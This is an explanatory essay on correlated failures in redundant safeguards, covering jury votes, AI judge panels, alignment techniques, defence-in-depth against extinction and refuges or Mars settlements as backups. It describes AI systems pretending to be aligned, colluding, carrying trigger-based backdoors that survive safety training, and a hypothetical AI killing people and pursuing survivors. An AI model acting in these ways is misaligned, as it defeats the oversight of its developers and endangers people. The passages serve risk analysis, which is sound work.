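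The 78 per cent figure for three pandemic methods depends on their failing independently. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a common cause defeats all three, such as a state that secretly builds the pathogen, ignores the safety rules, conceals the outbreak and designs the disease to escape vaccines. Each method still works 40 per cent of the time overall, and outside that scenario they fail independently. The chance that at least one works falls to 64 per cent. A fourth method of the same kind raises it to 68, and no number of them can raise it above 70. With only the original three methods, halving the chance of the common cause raises the chance that at least one works from 64 to 78 per cent.

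If three methods always succeed or fail together, using all three is exactly as good as using one, no matter how many must work. Combining them therefore no longer helps when each method's chance of success is above one-half, or hurts when it is below one-half.

People can fail for the same reason without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jurors who vote in secret but have all heard the same witnesses. A shared language, method or uncomfortably hot room can also make votes go wrong together. Suppose the evidence is clear in 80 per cent of trials and misleading in the rest, and each juror is right 90 per cent of the time when it is clear but only 30 per cent when it is misleading. A single juror is then right 78 per cent of the time overall, and a jury of five 83 per cent. But an enormous jury is right only 80 per cent of the time, because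 it gets every clear trial right and every misleading one wrong. Adding jurors can therefore make a jury less accurate even when the average juror is well above the one-half threshold.

Correlation limits the value of extra votes just as it limits the value of extra shares in a portfolio. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), if *N* voters have a correlation of ρ between each pair, their effective number is

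*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, nine voters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than two.

Researchers have recently measured this in panels of AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to two independent ones, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. To estimate how much this correlation weakens the majority vote, the researchers simulated judges that had the same patterns of error on items of the same difficulty but voted independently, and compared the simulated majority with the real one. They matched difficulty because judges can all get a hard question wrong without sharing any other weakness.

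*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The 98.4 per cent would be the relevant figure if one success were enough, as with vaccines, where a trial can show which one works. Reaching that accuracy here would require already knowing which model to believe on each question.

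A majority vote can still help when the voters' errors are correlated. The three classifiers in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* used the same underlying model, yet their majority was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a committee should require. Shared errors can change how many votes work best, and in the paper's model they leave some chance of a wrong answer however large the committee grows.

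### Whether AI alignment methods fail together

Some developers now plan to combine several imperfect techniques for aligning AI systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that has a 1 per cent chance of failure with ten that each have a 10 per cent chance. If the ten fail independently, they are far safer than the single technique, because all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is 10 per cent, and the single technique is ten times safer. Much less correlation would still remove the advantage of using ten, since a common cause that defeated all of them 1 per cent of the time would make them no safer than the single technique.

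Dung and Mai then took seven techniques and asked, from the existing literature and their own reasoning, which of seven conditions might make each one fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost, including any loss of performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
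- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour generally;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their table gives the following results, with short names for these conditions.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the system's answers | Capability, pretence, narrow training, judging, new situations |
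| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, narrow training, judging, new situations; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts such as honesty inside the model | Pretence, new situations |
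| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains the world but has no goals in it | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, new situations |

The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five conditions under which they may fail, so using all three gives a developer much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Six of the seven techniques may fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because that is the only failure condition they share. In the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, but Scientist AI needs a new design and new training methods, and nobody yet knows whether it would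 work with the other techniques.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. Suppose an existing technique fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, reduces the chance that both fail to 2 per cent. Adding one that fails only 5 per cent of the time, but always when the first does, reduces it only to 5 per cent.

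These results are tentative. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they ran no experiments. Their table records whether a technique might fail in a condition, but not how likely that is. Two techniques that share five conditions could seldom fail together, while two that share only one could often do so if that condition is almost certain to arise. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Finally, the analysis covers only training and design, so it leaves out measures such as monitoring, which may fail for different reasons.

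There is some experimental evidence that safety methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever its instructions contained a particular trigger. Training on human feedback, training on good examples, and training against deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

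## Divide effort between preventing, containing and surviving a catastrophe

Laboratory safety rules, early detection and fast vaccines each work against an engineered pandemic at a different stage. A fund that pays for several methods therefore has to choose which stages to cover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that an event must get through to end humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. Resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and recover.

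The boundaries between the layers are loose. Response includes preparations people make years in advance, if they limit the damage once a catastrophe has started, and a single measure can help in more than one layer.

### An engineered virus meets each layer

Suppose a terrorist group is trying to make and release a deadly virus. Prevention here means combating extremism and keeping dangerous information from the group, which would also hinder groups planning other kinds of attack. Laboratory safety rules would help much less, because they mostly guard against mistakes. Those rules would do far more to prevent an accidental leak of the same virus, even though the resulting pandemic might look the same.

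If the group succeeds, the outbreak grows in many small steps as one patient infects the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a cascading risk, and it leaves more time to respond than a danger that is global from the start. If cases double every three days, a government that acts two weeks sooner faces about a twenty-fifth as many cases. The response may still fail if the virus spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, or if countries don't trust each other enough to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping plans and response teams ready at all times, and checking that the disaster can't disable them. For example, a plan for a power cut shouldn't be stored only on a computer.

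A pandemic that killed most people might still spare submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a refuge, because a carrier would have to bring the virus to them. Terrorists who wanted nobody to survive might also anticipate these hiding places and plan for them. Any survivors would then have to rebuild, because a population that never recovers may fall to a later disaster that a technological civilisation could easily have avoided.

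### Three probabilities multiplied together

Let *c* be the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe within some period, such as this century. Let *g* be the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of extinction from this danger is

p = c × g × e

If c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2 per cent and the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000.

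The layers are protections in parallel, since all of them must fail. The formula doesn't require them to fail independently, because g and e are measured only over the cases that got past the earlier layers. If a common cause, such as a very capable attacker, tends to defeat all three layers, then g and e are high and the product is still correct. But g and e are hard to estimate. If the outbreaks that get past good prevention are unusually dangerous, an estimate of g based on ordinary outbreaks will be too low.

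Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, to 1 in 2,000. But equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking one point off c lowers p by a tenth, off g by a twentieth, and off e by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare how many times they could halve each probability, rather than how many points they could remove.

### The best split depends on how costs rise

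Using invented prices, suppose the first halving costs $100 million for prevention, $150 million for response and $250 million for resilience, and the fund has $1 billion.

If every later halving costs as much as the first, the fund should spend everything on prevention. It can then halve c ten times, which cuts the risk of extinction to about 1 in a million. An equal split among the layers would buy fewer than seven halvings in total and leave the risk at about 1 in 119,000. Under this assumption, the cheapest layer should get all the money however large the budget is.

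Now suppose each halving costs twice as much as the previous one in the same layer. The fund should keep buying whichever halving is cheapest.

| Next purchase | Cost | Total spent | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halving in prevention | $100m | $100m | 1 in 2,000 |
| First halving in response | $150m | $250m | 1 in 4,000 |
| Second halving in prevention | $200m | $450m | 1 in 8,000 |
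| First halving in resilience | $250m | $700m | 1 in 16,000 |
| Second halving in response | $300m | $1,000m | 1 in 32,000 |

The best split is $300 million for prevention, $450 million for response and $250 million for resilience. Spending the whole billion on prevention would halve the risk between three and four times, so it would stay above 1 in 16,000.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their advice to fund all three layers on costs that rise like this. Once people have made the easiest improvements in one layer, money does as much good in another layer or against another risk. But a budget may run out before that point. They accept that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". In the example, a fund with $100 million should spend it all on prevention, and a fund should spend money on resilience only if its budget exceeds $450 million.

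The whole world can meet this condition more easily than a single fund, which should start from what others have already paid for. If governments had already bought the first two halvings in prevention, the next would cost $400 million, and a fund with $150 million should spend it on response. One reader of the paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that people working on existential risk had neglected response and resilience relative to prevention. If that is right, a small donor may do best to give everything to one of the neglected layers.

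The starting probabilities of 10, 20 and 5 per cent did not affect either split. They matter if they change how much effort it takes to halve a probability, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make an exception to their advice for this reason. Halving a probability close to 100 per cent may be much harder than halving a small one. If, as Ord suggests, it takes the same resources to change any odds by a given factor, halving a 99 per cent probability takes about six times as much effort as halving a 10 per cent one. A fund should usually skip a layer with a probability close to 100 per cent and strengthen the others.

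The paper acknowledges that its argument is also limited to dividing money among the layers for one danger, or a fixed group of dangers, and doesn't cover how much each danger should get. It suggests that later work could give every danger its own three probabilities and costs, and then divide the whole budget at once.

They also leave out how one layer affects another. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment that would stop the disease from killing people, but they might also hinder terrorists. Success in one layer can also change which cases reach the next. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe consists of an 8 per cent chance of an accident, which would become global one time in ten, and a 2 per cent chance of an attack, which would become global six times in ten. If better laboratory rules halve the chance of an accident, c falls from 10 to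 6 per cent, but g rises from 20 to about 27 per cent because attacks make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes. If e stays the same, the risk of extinction falls by a fifth, although c has fallen by two-fifths.

### Dangers that leave prevention to do the work

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers by how they start, how they grow and how they could reach everyone. Each of these affects how much a given layer of defence can do. In the table, "leverage" means the damage becomes massive in a few large steps, such as an order to launch missiles.

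| Danger | How it starts | How it grows | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Cascade | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Nature | Global at once | People can't grow food |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | People can't grow food |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict | Leverage | Civilisation never recovers |
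| An AI system improves itself unexpectedly and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unforeseen harm | Leverage | The system seeks out survivors |

A large asteroid does worldwide damage as soon as it lands, so g is close to 100 per cent and there is little point in paying for a response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on prevention, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and on resilience, by securing food production. But 80,000 Hours reported in 2020 that no deflection method proposed by then would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction, so surviving the largest asteroids may depend mostly on resilience.

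Nuclear war leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step can stop the whole process, so response can still be worth funding if it targets the right step. The AI system in the table is harder to contain and to survive, because it might grow in very few steps and could anticipate people's plans for survival. Protection against it would therefore depend mostly on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that refuges with permanent crews might help even against a deliberate pursuer, but they don't estimate how much.

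The clearest cases for prevention are dangers that would kill people wherever they were. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) describes existential risk as a different product, hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is what strikes, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and the exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake, for example, is a serious risk only where vulnerable buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone. These factors have no defined units, so a fund can't use their product to work out how much to spend on each. Liu and colleagues make an exception to this formula for hazards so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a high-energy physics experiment that made the region of space around the Earth uninhabitable. People can deal with such a hazard only "head-on", by making sure it never happens.

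In the three-layer formula, g and e are then both 100 per cent, so p equals c. An experiment with a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong in this way would be as likely to end humanity as the virus with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A fund should spend all its money for this danger on prevention, and cancelling the experiment may be the cheapest form of prevention.

Prevention may also be impossible. Nobody can stop a nearby gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from space, and if one were strong enough to kill people all over the planet, response and resilience on Earth would not help.

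### Weak prevention raises the value of the other layers

Under the soundness condition, the fund would make prevention strong before paying for resilience. The table shows the effect of halving e from 5 to 2.5 per cent at three levels of prevention, with g held at 20 per cent.

| Chance of a catastrophe | Risk of extinction before | Risk of extinction after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 points |
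| 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.005 points |

Resilience, like a backup for Earth, is worth more when the first line of defence is weak. The same improvement in resilience is worth fifty times as much in the top row of the table as in the bottom row.

In every row, halving c would reduce the risk by exactly as much as halving e, so weak prevention doesn't make resilience a better purchase than prevention. It makes all work on this danger more valuable compared with work on other dangers, but the choice between the layers still depends on what each halving costs. If better prevention is cheap, the fund should pay for it first, whether the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent or 1 per cent, as long as the price of a halving is the same.

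Prevention has a further benefit that the extinction formula leaves out. With a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, halving c cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, while halving e leaves it at 2 per cent. A government responsible for people alive today should count that difference. For a fund concerned only with humanity's survival, the difference matters only if a global catastrophe would make later extinction more likely.

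### Conditions that weaken every layer

Some conditions weaken several layers of defence against many dangers at once. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor, and anything that lowers it a security factor. Something can be a risk factor even if it could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which can hinder global cooperation without becoming global.

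Bad global governance can weaken all three layers. Weak international institutions may fail to identify a danger or agree on how to prevent it. Distrust of governments can undermine the response to a disaster. A lack of public investment can leave the world without the alternative foods needed to survive a volcanic winter. Liu and colleagues count all of these among humanity's vulnerabilities, and argue that a fragile society could succumb to a minor shock. In their view, averting a pandemic or a nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or ecosystem collapse ended civilisation a few decades later.

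Tension between powerful countries is another risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing such weapons for decades, and that accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the convention. China also withdrew from climate talks with the United States that year because of a dispute over Taiwan. Each of these events made it harder for countries to prevent or contain an existential catastrophe.

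The probabilities for the three layers multiply, so small changes in all of them compound. If worse governance raises c, g and e by a tenth each, to 11, 22 and 5.5 per cent, the risk of extinction rises by about a third. If better governance lowers each by a tenth, the risk falls by 27 per cent, slightly more than if a programme cut just one of them by a quarter.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much lower the total existential risk would be without it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that eliminating the risk of war between great powers would cut the total over the next century by about a tenth. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so the reduction would be about 1 in 60. He puts the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000. If the benefit is proportional, cutting the risk of great-power war by one per cent would do more good than removing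 all those natural dangers. Ord remarked that people who care about existential risk tend to see an asteroid researcher as a colleague and somebody working on relations between America and China as an outsider, even though, by his estimates, great-power war adds far more to the total risk than asteroids do.

These figures can't simply be added up, because risk factors overlap. If a nuclear war could start by accident only when tension was high and a warning system also failed, the same risk would be counted in full under each condition.

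Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also worry about a first catastrophe that weakens the defences against a second. The deadliest accident in aviation history followed this pattern on a smaller scale. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, the crowding there forced planes to share a runway, and two of them collided. Ord is more sceptical about double catastrophes, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. This argument works for coincidences, but it has less force when the first event makes the second much more likely, as the attack did for the collision. The size of the second risk matters too. If climate change raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add more than a percentage point to the total existential risk on Ord's figures. Ord thinks climate change could raise other risks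 in this way, but his rough guess for its total contribution as a risk factor is only 0.1 to 1 per cent.

### Work on the core that serves many risks

Reducing a risk factor strengthens the core asset. It can help against dangers that nobody has foreseen, and the fund doesn't need to know which risk is largest before it starts. Whether it is better than targeted work still depends on how much the money can change. Suppose a governance programme would lower c, g and e by one per cent of their present values for every danger. If total existential risk is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, the programme would cut it by about 0.5 percentage points. That is better than a pandemic programme at the same price that removed a tenth of the 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, which would cut the total by 0.33 points. But if prevention is the only layer that works against unaligned AI, the governance programme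 cuts that risk by one per cent instead of three. Its total gain then falls to about 0.3 points, slightly less than the pandemic programme's.

Ord calls the idea of risk factors dangerous, because almost everything people already value, such as better education, may be a security factor. People who want to reduce existential risk could end up doing generic work that many others already do, and lose the advantage of concentrating on neglected dangers. 80,000 Hours has a similar reservation about trying to prevent great-power war, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it, and direct work on AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may achieve more.

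Improving the core can also backfire. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that closer global coordination can increase interdependence, which may spread failures if countries manage it badly. They also note that specialisation and interdependence can weaken resilience. Liu and colleagues compare such cases to illnesses that a doctor causes while treating a patient. For instance, joining every country's food supply into one efficient network might make famines rarer but a worldwide famine more likely. A fund should therefore favour cooperation that improves prevention and response, such as shared warnings and agreed safety rules, and be more careful with cooperation that would leave every country dependent on the same supplies.

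## Judge whether a refuge or second settlement is a real backup

A catastrophe on Earth could also ruin a refuge or a settlement on Mars in several ways, including through shared supplies. The earlier examples assumed the backup had an independent 50 per cent chance of working. To judge whether that figure fits a real proposal, a fund can ask whether the backup would survive the catastrophe, whether it could then keep going without outside support, and whether its people could resettle what was lost.

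A backup has to pass all three tests, so the chances multiply. Suppose a Mars settlement would escape half of the catastrophes that could end civilisation on Earth. If it escaped, it would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving without supplies from Earth, and if it survived, a 50 per cent chance of rebuilding. It would save civilisation in only 15 per cent of those catastrophes, even though each chance is at least 50 per cent.

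### Adding a common cause to the formula

Let r be the chance that Earth fails over the period, and c the share of Earth's catastrophes that also reach the backup. Let b be the chance that the backup fails by itself when the catastrophe spares it. Then

total risk = r × [c + (1 − c) × b]

In a share c of the cases where Earth fails, the same event also destroys the backup. In the rest, civilisation ends only if the backup then fails for a separate reason. When c is zero, the total risk follows the simple formula for protections in parallel, and when c is 100 per cent, the backup makes no difference. The table shows the total risk when Earth has a 20 per cent chance of failing.

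| Share of catastrophes reaching the backup | Backup fails half the time | Backup fails a tenth of the time | Backup never fails by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% | 14% | 9.2% | 8% |
| 80% | 18% | 16.4% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With c at 80 per cent, even a flawless backup leaves a risk of 16 per cent, and adding more backups with the same exposure can't lower it further. Making the backup more independent (lowering c) then reduces the risk more than making it more reliable (lowering b). With c at 80 per cent and b at 50, taking one point off c lowers the total risk by 0.1 points, while taking one point off b lowers it by 0.04. In general, taking a point off the larger of the two lowers the risk more.

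The right value of b is the chance that the settlement fails after Earth has gone. A settlement that has run smoothly for thirty years with regular deliveries may still have a b close to 100 per cent.

### Which catastrophes would spare a backup

Toby Ord accepts in *The Precipice* (in the box "Security Among the Stars?") that humanity could survive indefinitely if it lived in a growing number of places, each with its own independent chance of catastrophe. But he says this argument applies only to independent risks. In a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, he says that disease, war, tyranny and permanently locked-in bad values are correlated, meaning that a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another planet does. He calls unaligned AI and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated. (Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space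 that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached.) Ord concludes that settling other planets would help, but humanity would still have to tackle existential risk directly.

One reader of the box objected to the word "only", because a second planet gives partial protection against risks that are partly correlated. Tyranny on Earth, for example, might not spread to Mars. The formula supports the objection, since a backup that 80 per cent of catastrophes would reach still cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. But that protection is too small to change Ord's conclusion.

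Newberry judges that separating parts of civilisation is likely to be at least somewhat effective against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural and engineered pandemics, reckless geoengineering and lasting totalitarian rule. Separation is unlikely to be effective against unaligned AI, exploding stars, vacuum collapse and some scientific experiments that go wrong.

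Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is less hopeful, partly because he considers only refuges. Some catastrophes, such as runaway AI or self-replicating nanotechnology, are "overkill" because they would kill the people in the refuge too. Others are "underkill" because so many people would survive outside that nobody would need the refuge. Earthquakes are an example of underkill. Rock breaks before it can store enough energy for one much above magnitude 9.6, and a quake of about that size in Chile in 1960 was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Beckstead also thinks refuges would do little against climate change, whereas Newberry expects separation to help. They probably differ because people must eventually leave a refuge and live in whatever climate they find, while a settlement on another planet doesn't depend on the Earth's climate.

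The sharpest disagreement is about AI. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues against Ord that a hostile AI can't simply transmit itself to another world, because somebody there has to receive it. It adds that some settlers would leave Earth to cut themselves off, and might use their own AI systems to block messages. A commenter replied that the AI could send a killer probe, since a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. The post's author answered that only an AI with strange motives would pursue isolated settlers in the outer solar system. But c counts only the cases in which AI has already ended civilisation on Earth, and an AI that did so to seize every available resource would have the same reason to go to Pluto. The commenter therefore has the better argument within the solar system. Newberry considered sending people away in a ship too fast to catch,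 or one disguised as an asteroid, and expected both to be expensive and unreliable.

Protection against pandemics depends more on how people behave. *Pandemic Refuges* studies China and Western Australia, which kept Covid-19 out for long periods. Before the paper finished peer review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia had decided to open its borders. So isolation can fail because a disease becomes harder to stop, or because people no longer want to be isolated. A commenter on Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars*, an essay from a 2022 research fellowship, thinks space has an advantage here because a careless mistake with an airlock on Mars kills people at once, so settlers learn to be careful. In a bunker on Earth, one sleepy resident who orders a pizza could let in a virus, and nobody might notice for weeks.

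### The formula with Ord's estimates

Ord's 2020 estimates give a sense of how much a backup could achieve this century. The shares in the third column are invented, but they follow his division between risks that are somewhat correlated and those that are almost completely correlated. The backup has a 50 per cent chance of failing by itself.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | Assumed share reaching the backup | Risk the backup removes |
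|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 95% | 0.25 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 50% | 0.83 points |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 50% | 0.83 points |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 50% | 0.50 points |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 3 in 1,000 together | 10% | 0.14 points |
| Natural pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 2 in 10,000 together | 0% | 0.01 points |

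The average of c, weighted by the size of each danger, is 73 per cent. Ord's total risk then falls from 1 in 6 to 14.4 per cent, or about 1 in 7. (The last column adds up to slightly more because the separate estimates add up to more than 1 in 6.) A backup that never failed by itself would leave a risk of about 1 in 8.

Nearly two-thirds of the backup's benefit comes from protection against engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes, the usual arguments for a second planet, contribute almost nothing because Ord thinks them so unlikely. The result also depends heavily on how many AI catastrophes would reach the backup, which is disputed. If only half would, the total risk falls to 12.4 per cent instead of 14.4.

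These differences between dangers also determine when the soundness condition applies to backups. Suppose one danger would kill everybody everywhere and a second, independent danger would affect only Earth, each with a probability of 10 per cent. A backup that works half the time raises the probability of survival by 4.5 percentage points. If the danger that kills everybody rises to 50 per cent, the backup adds only 2.5 points, because that danger is more likely to kill the people in the backup too. If the danger confined to Earth rises to 50 per cent instead, the backup adds 22.5 points. So a higher main risk makes a backup less valuable if the danger would reach it, and more valuable otherwise. Someone who fears AI most, and expects it to reach Mars, therefore has a reason to work on AI risk before a Mars settlement. Someone who mainly fears nuclear war doesn't have that reason, though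 they may have others.

### Living without Earth

If a Mars settlement imports its medicines and computer chips from Earth, a pandemic that kills everyone on Earth will also kill the settlers, though more slowly, even if the disease never reaches Mars. Lankhof therefore thinks it extremely important to stop local disasters from having knock-on effects elsewhere. But a settlement that makes everything for itself gives up the gains from trade, and Lankhof describes a trade-off between economic viability and security.

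How independent a refuge must be depends on how long Earth stays dangerous. Beckstead describes several existing places where people could shelter, none of them built to restart civilisation. American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, Switzerland's communal bunkers hold food for four and a half months, and one private company claims that its shelters can support people for six months to five years. All of these might last long enough if a virus died out within three months of killing its last host, but only the best of the private shelters would if dust blocked the sun and harvests failed for three years.

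A commenter on Lankhof's essay argues that self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, because Mars settlers wouldn't need to live without Earth forever if they could outlast the catastrophe and still had the means for a couple of trips back. The commenter thinks a settlement could plausibly be a useful backup of this kind by 2050 or 2060. Another commenter thinks self-sustaining colonies are unlikely in the next 60 years unless something like advanced AI or nanotechnology comes first. Neither gives a model or a cost estimate, so a fund shouldn't put much weight on either forecast.

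Settlers on another planet also have no simpler way of life to fall back on. If machines break down in a refuge on Earth, people may be able to go outside and farm. Settlers on Mars need working technology at least as good as today's in order to breathe.

A refuge that has to stay sealed, however, shares some problems with a space settlement. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) considers underground refuges that can do without the surface. Its proposals include making food by chemical synthesis instead of growing it, and removing waste heat through networks of pipes, with the refuge close to running groundwater or set in ice. A sealed refuge with a large food store but no way to get rid of its heat would not be a real backup.

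### Resettling what was lost

A refuge saves civilisation only if its survivors leave descendants. The number of people needed to start again may be quite small. Beckstead quotes an earlier paper in which Matheny cites an argument that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Matheny also notes that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. It would take 100 people thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but Matheny considers that a small setback compared with extinction.

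The survivors would have to be the right people, though, including both men and women. The American government first built Mount Weather, one of its nuclear war bunkers, as an all-male facility. Survivors would also have fewer resources than their ancestors did. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* points out that later civilisations would lack almost all of the fossil fuels on which ours was built. That may make rebuilding harder but not impossible, and the shortage would affect people who kept their technology less than people who had to start again with farming.

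The refuge must also do something that other survivors couldn't. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without modern technology, and a catastrophe would have to kill all of them before a bunker held the last humans. Beckstead can think of only two proposed events that might plausibly do this: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon with unusually long-lasting fallout) built for the same purpose. After a famine or a social collapse, a few hundred people from a refuge would add little to the world's remaining population, food and skills. They might still help because they were isolated and well organised, which Beckstead considers the most promising case for refuges.

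### Butterflies and civilisations

Some butterflies live in small groups on separate meadows. They fly poorly, and a storm or a disease of their food plants can wipe out any group. The species survives because the wind occasionally carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. Ecologists call this arrangement a metapopulation. Every group eventually dies out, but the metapopulation can survive if butterflies resettle empty meadows fast enough.

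Newberry credits the example to Anders Sandberg, who applied the same idea to civilisations in his unpublished book *Grand Futures*. In Sandberg's model, settlements found new ones and resettle places where others have died. On fairly reasonable assumptions about those rates, humanity could expect to last into the distant future even though each settlement remained fragile. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that civilisations don't seem to become more likely to collapse as they age, which suggests they fall through bad luck. If so, the best protection is to have several, so that the others can "pick up the pieces" when one crashes.

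Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give a simple version of the balance for settlements spread over a galaxy. If a settlement lasts for an average time T and would take a time F to found another while empty sites are plentiful, the share of usable sites that end up settled is

1 − F/T

Settlements that each last 1,000 years and found a new one every 250 years would fill three-quarters of the sites. If founding one took more than 1,000 years, they would all die out. In simulations, some groups of close neighbours survived even though the formula predicted that they would disappear, because each could quickly resettle the others. Distance may protect a settlement from what happens elsewhere, but it also slows rescue. Newberry mentions an extreme case that Ord considered, in which humanity spreads to regions so far apart that nothing,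 including disasters and settlers, could ever travel between them.

That formula describes a large number of settlements. With only a few, bad luck can end them all even when founding outpaces death. Suppose settlements found new ones at twice the rate at which they die. The next event for a lone settlement is then a founding with probability 2/3 and its own death with probability 1/3. Let q be the chance that it and all its descendants eventually die out. A death ends the line immediately, while a founding leaves two settlements whose lines must both die out, so

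q = 1/3 + 2/3 × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. The correct one is 1/2, because the chance that the line has already ended starts at zero and rises towards the smaller solution without passing it. A civilisation that begins with one settlement therefore has a 1/2 chance of dying out. If it begins with five independent settlements, all five lines must end for it to die out, which happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32.

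| Foundings per death | One settlement dies out | Five settlements die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the gambler who bets a fixed stake each time, with the founding of a settlement as a win and the death of one as a loss. The soundness condition holds here too, in the sense that having more settlements protects humanity permanently only if each one more than replaces itself. Settlements that can't do this still delay extinction. If five settlements each have an independent 50 per cent chance of failing each century and nobody replaces them, the chance that at least one survives is 97 per cent after one century and about 0.5 per cent after ten.

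### What more settlements cannot fix

All of these figures assume that settlements fail independently. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows how few copies would be needed if that were true. Suppose each copy of a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of failing per century, and survivors quickly replace any copies that fail. A civilisation that starts with one copy and adds another each time its age grows fivefold has about a 44 per cent chance of surviving for ever, and would need only nine copies after a million centuries. If it added a copy only each time its age grew twentyfold, it would be certain to die out eventually.

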